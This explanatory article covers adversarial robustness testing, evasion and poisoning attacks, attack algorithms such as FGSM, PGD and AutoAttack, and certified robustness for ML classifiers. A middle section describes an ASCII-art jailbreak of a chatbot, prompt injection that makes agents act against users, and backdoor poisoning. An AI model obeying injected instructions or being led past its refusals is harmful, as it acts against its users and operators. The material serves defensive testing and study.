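# Adversarial Robustness Testing and Secure Retraining of Machine Learning Models

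## What attackers can change, and where testing and retraining fit

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct or permitted outputs while someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Testers craft hostile inputs, run them through the model and count the failures. Developers then often retrain the model on those failures. Secure retraining means doing this under controls on data, code and release, so that the update does not let in corrupted data or weaken protections the model already had.

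Attacks on machine learning are older than today's AI systems. In 2004, researchers fooled the simple classifiers inside spam filters, and in 2006 others corrupted the training of a program that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks. This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that also collects much of the field's vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as voluntary guidance.

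### From training data to a deployed model

To build a mail filter, for example, a developer collects past messages (the training data, X) and labels each one "spam" or "legitimate" (Y). The model F is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (ω). A training algorithm adjusts ω until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so that F(ω, X) ≈ Y. The developer checks the trained model on messages not used in training, then deploys it to classify new, unlabeled messages.

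Developers usually have to keep retraining a model after they deploy it. Spammers change their wording and ordinary mail changes too, so the developer of a spam filter gathers recent messages, labels them and retrains the filter. Operators of industrial control systems do the same with their attack detectors, because a plant's normal signals drift over time. Some systems update themselves continually as data arrives. Many developers also start from somebody else's model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and 48.1% did this.

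At each of these steps an attacker may find something to alter or exploit:

| What the attacker controls | When | Example with a mail filter | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | Training and retraining | Sending mail that the developer will later collect | Data poisoning |
| Labels | Training and retraining | Marking one's own spam as "not spam" | Label flipping, a kind of data poisoning |
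| Code | Training | Tampering with an open-source library | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model parameters | Training, or supply of a ready-made model | Publishing a doctored model for others to fine-tune | Model poisoning |
| Inputs | Deployment | Rewording a message until it passes | Evasion |
| Queries | Deployment | Sending trial messages and watching which arrive | Black-box evasion, theft of the model |

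In the survey, 39.5% of practitioners reported that outsiders could submit queries to their model, 7.7% that outsiders could reach the model itself, and 6.6% that outsiders could reach their training data. These figures are self-reports from volunteers, and a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the access questions, so they give an order of magnitude at best. Even among practitioners who said that nobody outside could access their training data, a tenth drew more than 75% of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before it was collected.

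### Evasion, poisoning and the harm they do

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. An altered input that produces a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data to change the model itself, so everyone who later uses that model gets the altered behaviour.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later presents the same trigger in an input. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This makes them harder to carry out, and only 4.7% of the practitioners in the survey reported outside access to both.

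The attacks available also depend on whether the attacker controls the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a public malware-scanning service, but antivirus engines decide whether to label it as malicious. An attacker in that position has to attempt clean-label poisoning, which means supplying training examples without controlling their labels.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by the harm the attacker intends. An availability attack makes the system useless or unreachable for everybody, for instance by poisoning a mail filter until it blocks so much legitimate mail that staff switch it off. An integrity attack leaves the system working for most people but makes it serve the attacker in chosen cases, such as letting one spammer's messages through without a noticeable drop in overall accuracy. Evasion and backdoor attacks are both integrity attacks. Privacy attacks extract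 information about the training data or the model, such as whether a particular patient's record was in a medical dataset. They need different tests and defences and are not covered here, but they can also affect robustness, because an attacker who has copied a model can study the copy at leisure and then attack the original.

### What the attacker knows

A test result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attacks usually fall into three categories according to how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*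 (2024) uses "black-box" for attackers with partial knowledge of the model, which Vassilev and colleagues would probably call grey-box, so a reader comparing two "black-box" results should check what each attacker was given.

Few real attackers have white-box access. Grosse and colleagues found the conditions for white-box evasion in 4.1% of their sample and the conditions for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Testers still use white-box attacks to measure how the model performs in the worst case, and because secrecy is weak protection. A model can leak, or its owner may publish the parameters. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often still work.

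Grosse and colleagues' criticism in the survey that research is too generous to attackers seems partly justified for black-box work. Of the eleven published black-box attacks they compared with practice, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Practitioners most often allowed no queries at all (36.5%), while about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 and another 15.5% or so set no limit. But an attack that takes 500 queries also works against a system with no limit, so this mismatch seems less reassuring than it first looks. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and excluded people who work only with products such as ChatGPT.

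### How large a change counts

Evasion would be trivial if attackers could change an input without restriction, because they could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Testers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the test allows. For an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model give the wrong answer on x + δ.

To call one change "larger" than another, we need a measure of distance. For example, an attacker might change an input x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), the brightness of three pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

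- The L∞ distance is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.04.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

With ε = 0.04 the test allows this alteration under L∞ and forbids it under L2. The gap widens with the size of the input. An attacker who shifts all three numbers by 0.04 still has an L∞ distance of 0.04, but the L2 distance is now about 0.07. Do the same to every number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 of them, and the L2 distance is about 15.5. An ε is therefore meaningless until the tester names the distance and the scale of the inputs. (A less common measure, L0, simply counts how many numbers changed. Here it is 2.)

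Small budgets are practical because if every pixel changes only slightly, the correct answer cannot have changed, and nobody has to relabel the altered images. Criminals don't keep to this limit. Vassilev and colleagues report two cases. In one, researchers examined 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring. In the other, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Most of these alterations would lie far outside a typical small ε, so a model can do well on a small-budget test and still be fooled by a cropped logo.

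Other kinds of data also restrict what an attacker can change. An altered program file must still run, and altered network traffic must still be valid, so a numerically small change may be impossible in practice.

### Counting failures

Suppose a tester has 100 labelled images and the model classifies 90 of them correctly, so its ordinary, or clean, accuracy is 90%. The tester attacks those 90 images within the budget, and the model misclassifies 36 of them. It still classifies 54 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 54 out of 100, or 54%. The attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%. The two figures do not sum to 100% because robust accuracy is measured over all 100 images, while the attack success rate excludes the ten that the tester did not need to attack because the model already got them wrong.

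Attack success rate can also be calculated per attempt instead of per image. If the tester made five attempts on each of the 90 images and 45 of the 450 attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt is 10%, although attacks succeeded at least once on 40% of the images. The choice matters most for systems whose answers vary from run to run. If an attacker can retry freely, the higher rate is the relevant one. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute's average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it repeated its attacks.

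Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. A better attack with the same budget might cause the model to misclassify some of the 54 images it still got right, and the 36 images that the first attack caused it to misclassify would still count as failures. The measured 54% is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, because it measures average performance on ordinary inputs rather than performance in the worst case. Optimising a model for either clean accuracy or robustness often reduces the other.

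### When the input is a whole message

The description so far fits predictive models, which choose a label or estimate a number. Generative models produce text, images or other content, and the main example is the large language models behind chatbots. These are trained in more stages. A developer first pre-trains the model on a vast amount of text, much of it collected from the internet, and then fine-tunes it on sample answers and human preferences, partly to discourage harmful output. Often one organisation trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds the product, so the people who discover a failure may be unable to retrain the model that caused it.

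An attacker on a chatbot usually writes his own message, as long as he likes, instead of changing an existing input by some small ε, so measuring distance is little help. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, users drew a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters and got harmful information that the chatbot withheld when they typed the plain English word. The two prompts were very different strings with the same meaning. Testers of language models therefore have to define the attacker's limits differently, for example by the number of attempts or by which parts of the text he can write.

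That last limit matters because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any web page or e-mail it has to read as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. If the model runs as an agent with tools to send mail or execute code, the hidden instructions can make it take those actions as well as give a bad answer.

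For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth harm, misuse, in which the attacker gets the system to produce what its owner has tried to block. Scoring also changes because the right reply is not labelled in advance. Somebody has to judge whether a reply was harmful or an action unauthorised, and testers mostly report attack success rates.

### The cycle, and the difficulty in it

Whatever the kind of model, the work of making it robust tends to run in a loop:

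1. Test the current version with attacks that fit a stated threat model.
2. Collect the failures and look for what they have in common.
3. Retrain on them, with the correct answers attached.
4. Test again, using the old attacks and also new ones aimed at the retrained version.
5. Release the new version, and keep the old one in a state that can be restored.
6. Monitor inputs and outputs in use, and take what turns up back to the first step.

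Retraining, the third step, repairs known failures but also lets new data into the model, and some of that data comes from the people the developer is defending against. Misclassified messages reach the developer through user reports, logs and submitted samples, all of which an attacker can write. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) counts corrupted user feedback as data poisoning for this reason. Stored data is also exposed because organisations often keep their datasets for future retraining in a single location (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues review real poisoning attacks on a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. In these incidents, the attackers acted after release, "counting on the fact that models are continuously updated."

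Defensive components can be affected in the same way. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) considers a security classifier with a drift detector, which flags incoming data that no longer resembles the training data and retrains itself as new samples arrive. The attacker in its threat model does not know the classifier's architecture, the retraining schedule or the defences, but knows roughly what the data looks like, can query the system and can slip samples into the training data. The attacker feeds in poisoned samples over successive periods to try to make the detector accept as normal inputs that it should flag.

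Retraining also makes earlier test results out of date. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre lists this among the reasons machine learning is hard to secure, since developers must reassess security with each new version of a model and continual learning may produce several versions a day. Retraining on every new sample fixes known failures sooner than retraining rarely, but it leaves little time to inspect the data or repeat the tests before the next version is live.

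## Searching for inputs that fool a classifier

Testers need a search for adversarial examples that a computer can repeat on every new version of a model. They get one by writing the attack as an optimisation problem. Training relies on a loss function L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer y a low probability, and adjusts the parameters to make that number small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the same number large:

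maximise L(x + δ, y), where δ is no larger than ε and x + δ is still a valid input.

For a neural network, this function has many peaks, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the highest one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a mail filter describes each message by three numbers between 0 and 1, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and blocks the message if the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.5 is above zero. The message (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the filter blocks it.

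The spammer may change each number by at most ε, which is an L∞ limit. Lowering the first number by ε takes 2ε off the score, raising the second by ε takes off ε, and lowering the third by ε takes off 3ε. Together these changes lower the score by 6ε, and no other change within the limit lowers it more. The decision flips when 6ε exceeds 0.4, or when ε is above about 0.067. With ε = 0.07, the message becomes (0.33, 0.27, 0.03) and scores −0.02.

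The same arithmetic becomes much more dangerous when the input has many numbers. Take a linear model of a 224 by 224 colour image, with 150,528 inputs, and let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.004, about one step on the usual 0–255 scale, in the worst direction moves the score by about 6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.016. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this reasoning to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. They also tried it on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones, with ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale. (That is a large budget, though people can still read the digits.)

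### Following the gradient

In a neural network the effect of each input number depends on all the others, so the attacker can't read it off a list of weights. He can compute the gradient instead, which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

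The attack changes every number by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the spam message, the signs are (−, +, −), which gives the change worked out above. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the attacker must then clip any value that has left the valid range, such as 0–255 for a pixel.

FGSM needs one gradient, so it is very cheap. It finds the worst case for a linear model, but in a neural network the gradient changes along the way, and the direction that looked best at x may be a poor one by the time the input has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

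1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is now further than ε from x, project it back, meaning replace it with the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then restart from other random points and keep the best result.

Projection is simple under L∞. With ε = 0.04, the spam message's first number must stay between 0.36 and 0.44, so if a step takes it to 0.35, projection moves it back to 0.36. Under L2, if the whole change is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε.

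In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show how much the extra steps matter. They attacked a network already trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

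Restarting the attack from different random points also makes it stronger. On the same team's network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 40 steps of PGD from a single start left 93.2% accuracy, and using 20 starts lowered it to 90.4%. The team also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The local maxima of the loss that it found were far apart but had similar values, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones.

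### Looking for the smallest change

PGD fixes ε and looks for the highest loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer t, which makes it a targeted attack. (An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer.) Its L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. The function f measures how far the model is from answering t. It uses the logits, the raw scores that a classifier later converts into probabilities. If the highest logit among the other classes is 5 and the logit for t is 3, then f is 2. It falls to zero when t catches up.

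The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and never fools the model, while a value that is too large produces a wrong answer but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the whole search with different values, using binary search to find the smallest c that works. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target, although 1,000 steps per value was usually nearly as good.

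The search must also produce a valid image. The attacker writes each pixel as a function whose output always stays between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to them can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore round first, search neighbouring values if rounding has spoiled the attack, and only then count a success.

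"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" introduced an attack to test defensive distillation, a retraining method that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every image. Part of the improvement came from the choice of loss function. The best of seven candidates produced changes about a third the size of those produced by the worst, cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended.

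A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each image, so the tester can read off results for several budgets at once. If the distances for five correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, the attack breaks two of them at ε = 0.5 and four at ε = 1. For the spam message, the smallest L2 change has length 0.4/√14, or about 0.107. The L∞ change that just flips the classification has a slightly greater L2 length, about 0.115, because it moves all three numbers equally instead of moving those with larger weights more.

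### When the tester can only send queries

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the model's gradients. A tester who has only a product's public interface, or who wants to know what an outsider could do, has to work from the outputs the model returns.

When a service returns confidence scores, a tester can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. Raising the spam message's first number to 0.41 gives a score of 0.42, and lowering it to 0.39 gives 0.38. Dividing the 0.04 change in score by the 0.02 change in input gives 2, the hidden weight. The ZOO attack works this way, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a catalogue of test methods from a European standards body. At two queries per number, one full gradient for the 224 by 224 image would take 301,056 queries, so ZOO estimates the gradient for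 only a sample of the numbers at each step.

Square Attack also uses scores but does without gradients altogether. It alters a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model, keeps the alteration if it brings the model closer to a mistake, and stops at the first wrong answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave it 5,000 queries per image. On an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues it brought accuracy down to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack in the same test left 90.57%. This doesn't refute the conjecture about PGD, which covers only attacks that rely on gradients. But a tester who had relied on gradients alone would have missed some of the failures. (ETSI's comparison table rates the attack's query efficiency as low and its text calls it high. Croce and Hein say it beats other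 black-box attacks on this measure, so the text seems nearer the mark.)

If the service returns only a label, the tester can still make a decision-based attack. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to make the model wrong, then moves back towards the original image until it reaches the boundary where the label flips. If each query halves the gap, ten queries locate that boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attack then tries random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the model still misclassifies it. HopSkipJump saves queries by estimating the boundary's direction. In essence, it makes small random changes around a boundary point, checks which ones flip the label, and averages them.

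Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They support this figure by citing work on Bayesian optimisation, a more efficient way of choosing the next query. The figure is therefore not an estimate for the Boundary Attack, whose query efficiency ETSI rates as low.

Transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made on a substitute model, may need no trial queries. The tester can train the substitute on similar data or on the target's outputs. Researchers used a substitute of this kind to get past Proofpoint's e-mail protection. The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Examples made on a separately trained copy left it at 64.2%, and examples made on a copy with ordinary training left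 it at 86.0%, almost the same as its clean accuracy. A transfer test may therefore fail only because the tester built the wrong substitute.

| Attack | What the tester needs | Cost for one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Gradients | One gradient |
| PGD | Gradients | 7 to 100 steps per start in Mądry and colleagues' tests |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | Up to 200,000 steps per target in the original comparison |
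| ZOO | Confidence scores | Two queries for each number estimated, at every step |
| Square Attack | Confidence scores | Up to 5,000 queries in Croce and Hein's tests |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Labels only | No fixed number; HopSkipJump needs fewer |
| Transfer | A substitute model | One query per finished example, plus any used to train the substitute |

### AutoAttack and the case for fixed settings

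All these attacks have settings, and the people who built the defence often choose them. A badly chosen step size makes a weak defence look strong, even if nobody intended it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to choose these settings.

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

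The loss itself causes a second problem. Take a model with three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. It gives the correct class a probability of about 87%, and the cross-entropy loss has a useful gradient. Now multiply all the logits by 100. The model makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1, the computed gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. (Researchers call this gradient masking.) Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

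−(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

In the example, the new loss equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the new loss.

Changing the loss seems to have mattered more than changing the step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most effective fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. Setting the step size automatically lowered it to 54.00%, and adding the new loss lowered it further to 48.53%.

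AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, also for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A CIFAR-10 model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy shows most clearly why the attacks need to vary. FAB fooled the model on no images, leaving accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%. The targeted Auto-PGD attack lowered accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. Each of the four did much worse than the best of the others on at least one model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy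 and just under 12 for the targeted version.

Croce and Hein ran the same set of attacks on 49 models that had no random component, without adjusting it for any of them. For 48 models, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, it was within 0.03 points of the published figure.

This record largely explains why AutoAttack became the standard test for image classifiers. Two laboratories can run it on the same model and get comparable numbers without having to trust each other's tuning. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, because another attack sometimes finds failures that AutoAttack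 misses. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test". Researchers also ask for adaptive attacks, because a fixed test can't adapt to an unusual defence and developers can end up tuning a model to pass it.

### Objects, programs and network traffic

The attacks so far require direct control over every input number, which someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have. A camera photographs the sign from many distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Expectation over transformation therefore maximises the average loss over many simulated views. At each step the attacker simulates views with random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, computes a gradient for each view, and updates the pattern using the average.

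Vassilev and colleagues describe several physical attacks. Black and white stickers fooled a road-sign classifier under different conditions, and printed spectacle frames let the wearer evade a face recognition system or impersonate someone else. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once. For physical attacks, limiting the area or position of the sticker makes more sense than limiting the change to each pixel to a small ε. Testers should also try ordinary disguises. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face check, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

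Malware raises a different difficulty because detectors classify numerical features extracted from a program, such as which permissions it requests and which functions it calls. A gradient attack on these features might remove a permission that the malware needs to work, or produce a combination of features that no real program could have. Even when a suitable program exists, the attacker still has to find it, because there is generally no formula for turning features back into code.

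Pierazzi and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, defined the attack in the problem space, which here means the program itself. The attacker searches through changes he can make to a working program, and the program's features change as a result. Pierazzi's group used this approach to build working Android malware that evades detection.

These constraints can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the three numbers in the mail-filter example were features of a program, and the attacker could add material but not remove any. Only the second feature has a negative weight, so the attacker would have to raise it alone, by 0.4 instead of 0.067. The classifier would pass a test with a small ε on this program, but the attacker may be able to add as much harmless code as they like, because the change doesn't have to be invisible to a person.

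Network traffic has similar dependencies. If a connection carries 10 packets averaging 500 bytes, the total is 5,000 bytes. An attack that raises the packet count to 12 must also raise the total or lower the average. Otherwise, it describes traffic that cannot exist. The FENCE method preserves such relations while it follows gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues instead learned the relations from data and projected each adversarial example back onto inputs that satisfy them, much as PGD projects back into its budget. According to Vassilev and colleagues, both teams found that attacks designed for images produce infeasible examples in this setting. A high attack success rate on altered features is therefore weak evidence about real malware or traffic until someone builds and runs the altered item.

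### A test protocol for a deployed classifier

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a deployed model robust if its performance stays within a permitted tolerance under a stated set of changes. The team should write down the set of changes and the tolerance before seeing any results. More failures are acceptable in a spam filter than in a system that supports clinical decisions.

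The sample should come from recent inputs that the model has not trained on, and people should check the labels. It should include enough of the cases an attacker would care about. For a spam filter, most of the test items should be spam, because a spammer wants spam to get through and gains little from having ordinary mail blocked. A larger sample also reduces the margin of error. If robust accuracy is 54%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about ten percentage points with 100 items, three with 1,000 and one with 10,000.

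The attack budget should come from the threat model. For images, testers should state the distance measure and the pixel scale, and try several values of ε, because testing only one can miss a sharp drop in accuracy just above it. Very large values are meaningless because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image into uniform grey. For programs and traffic, testers should list the permitted edits and check that each altered item still works.

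A good test of an image classifier starts with AutoAttack, run with full access to the model. The tester then attacks the complete product through its real interface, with its usual preprocessing and query limits, using a query attack and a transfer attack. The test should also include the simple tricks that criminals use, such as cropping and blurring. If the model's answers vary randomly, the tester should average over repeated runs; Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step for such models. ETSI also tells testers to check that the system does not detect the test inputs and bypass its normal operation to pass.

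Croce and Hein published their code for AutoAttack. Two open-source libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, collect many of the other attacks, but a tester should check the latest release date and supported software versions before relying on either. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits the sign function from the FGSM formula, which makes it a different attack. A tester can use the mail-filter example to check any library's FGSM. With ε = 0.07 and the standard logistic loss, real FGSM flips the decision, while the version without the sign function leaves the score just above zero.

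Testers should also set the stopping rule in advance. The attack on each item should stop at the first success or when it has used its full allowance of steps, restarts and queries. Before ending the whole test, testers should double the allowance and check whether robust accuracy falls further. If it doesn't, they should still try a different kind of attack, because Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps even when better adversarial examples exist. ETSI describes coverage measures, which count how many of a network's neurons the test inputs have activated, but warns against using them alone.

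The report should give the model version, the sample, the budget, the attacks and their settings, the attacker's access, and both clean and robust accuracy, so that somebody else can repeat the test. Ben Braiek and Khomh also give a robustness score, which divides accuracy on altered inputs by clean accuracy. A model with 90% clean and 54% robust accuracy scores 0.6, as does one with 60% and 36%, so the report still needs both accuracies. The team should also keep the successful adversarial examples. These often transfer between models, so ETSI considers a database of them worthwhile, and the team can run them against the next version before starting a new search.

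## Mathematical guarantees against altered inputs and altered training data

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, such as the 54 out of 100 images in the earlier example. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's prediction on a particular input, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. If a tester can prove this for 40 of the 54 images, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 54%. The lower figure is the certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof. The other 14 images are undecided because the tester has found neither an attack nor a proof.

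The hand calculation for the linear mail filter in the previous section proved that no attack with ε below 0.066 can flip the decision. Proving this kind of guarantee for a neural network requires more complex methods.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the class that f outputs most often. A small adversarial change to x barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often f outputs each class.

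Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how many votes it can change. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same for every change whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

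The proof considers the worst possible f. Among all two-class classifiers that return the top class on 99% of noisy copies, the one whose top class loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the input a distance d, the top class keeps a share Φ(2.326 − d/σ) of this classifier's votes. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to about 91%, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the class loses its majority. Because f could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. The proof requires no assumptions about the internal structure of f, so it works for a network of any size.

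In practice, the tester has to estimate pA by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies (100 in Cohen and colleagues' tests) and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a large new set of copies (100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a cautious lower bound on pA, chosen so that it is too high in at most 0.1% of runs, and set pB to 1 − pA.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, report the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

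If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, this caution reduces the radius of 1.16 by only about 0.02. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on pA is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed roughly 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With 100 copies and the same σ, the cap is about 0.75.

This makes certificates slow to compute. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each image. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could raise that rate by making a change within the certified radius that leaves the votes almost tied.

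The noise also lowers accuracy, even though the developer trains f on noisy images. The smoothed ImageNet classifier with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 reached 49%, with 67% clean accuracy. The best at radius 1 reached 37%, with 57% clean accuracy, and the best at radius 3 reached 12%, with 44% clean accuracy. (The paper also lists 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level, so the σ is probably a misprint.) *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that obtained larger radii by adding adversarial training.

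These radii allow only small changes to each value when the changes are spread across a whole image. A change of L2 length 1 can move one colour value across the whole 0–255 scale, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. But changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by a single step has an L2 length of 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16 worked out above. Gaussian noise certifies only L2 distance, so researchers have looked for other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

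### Bounds for the network itself

Smoothing gives a guarantee for the vote, but not for the original network f. To prove a guarantee for f, a verifier has to work through its layers. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range for each value in the later layers.

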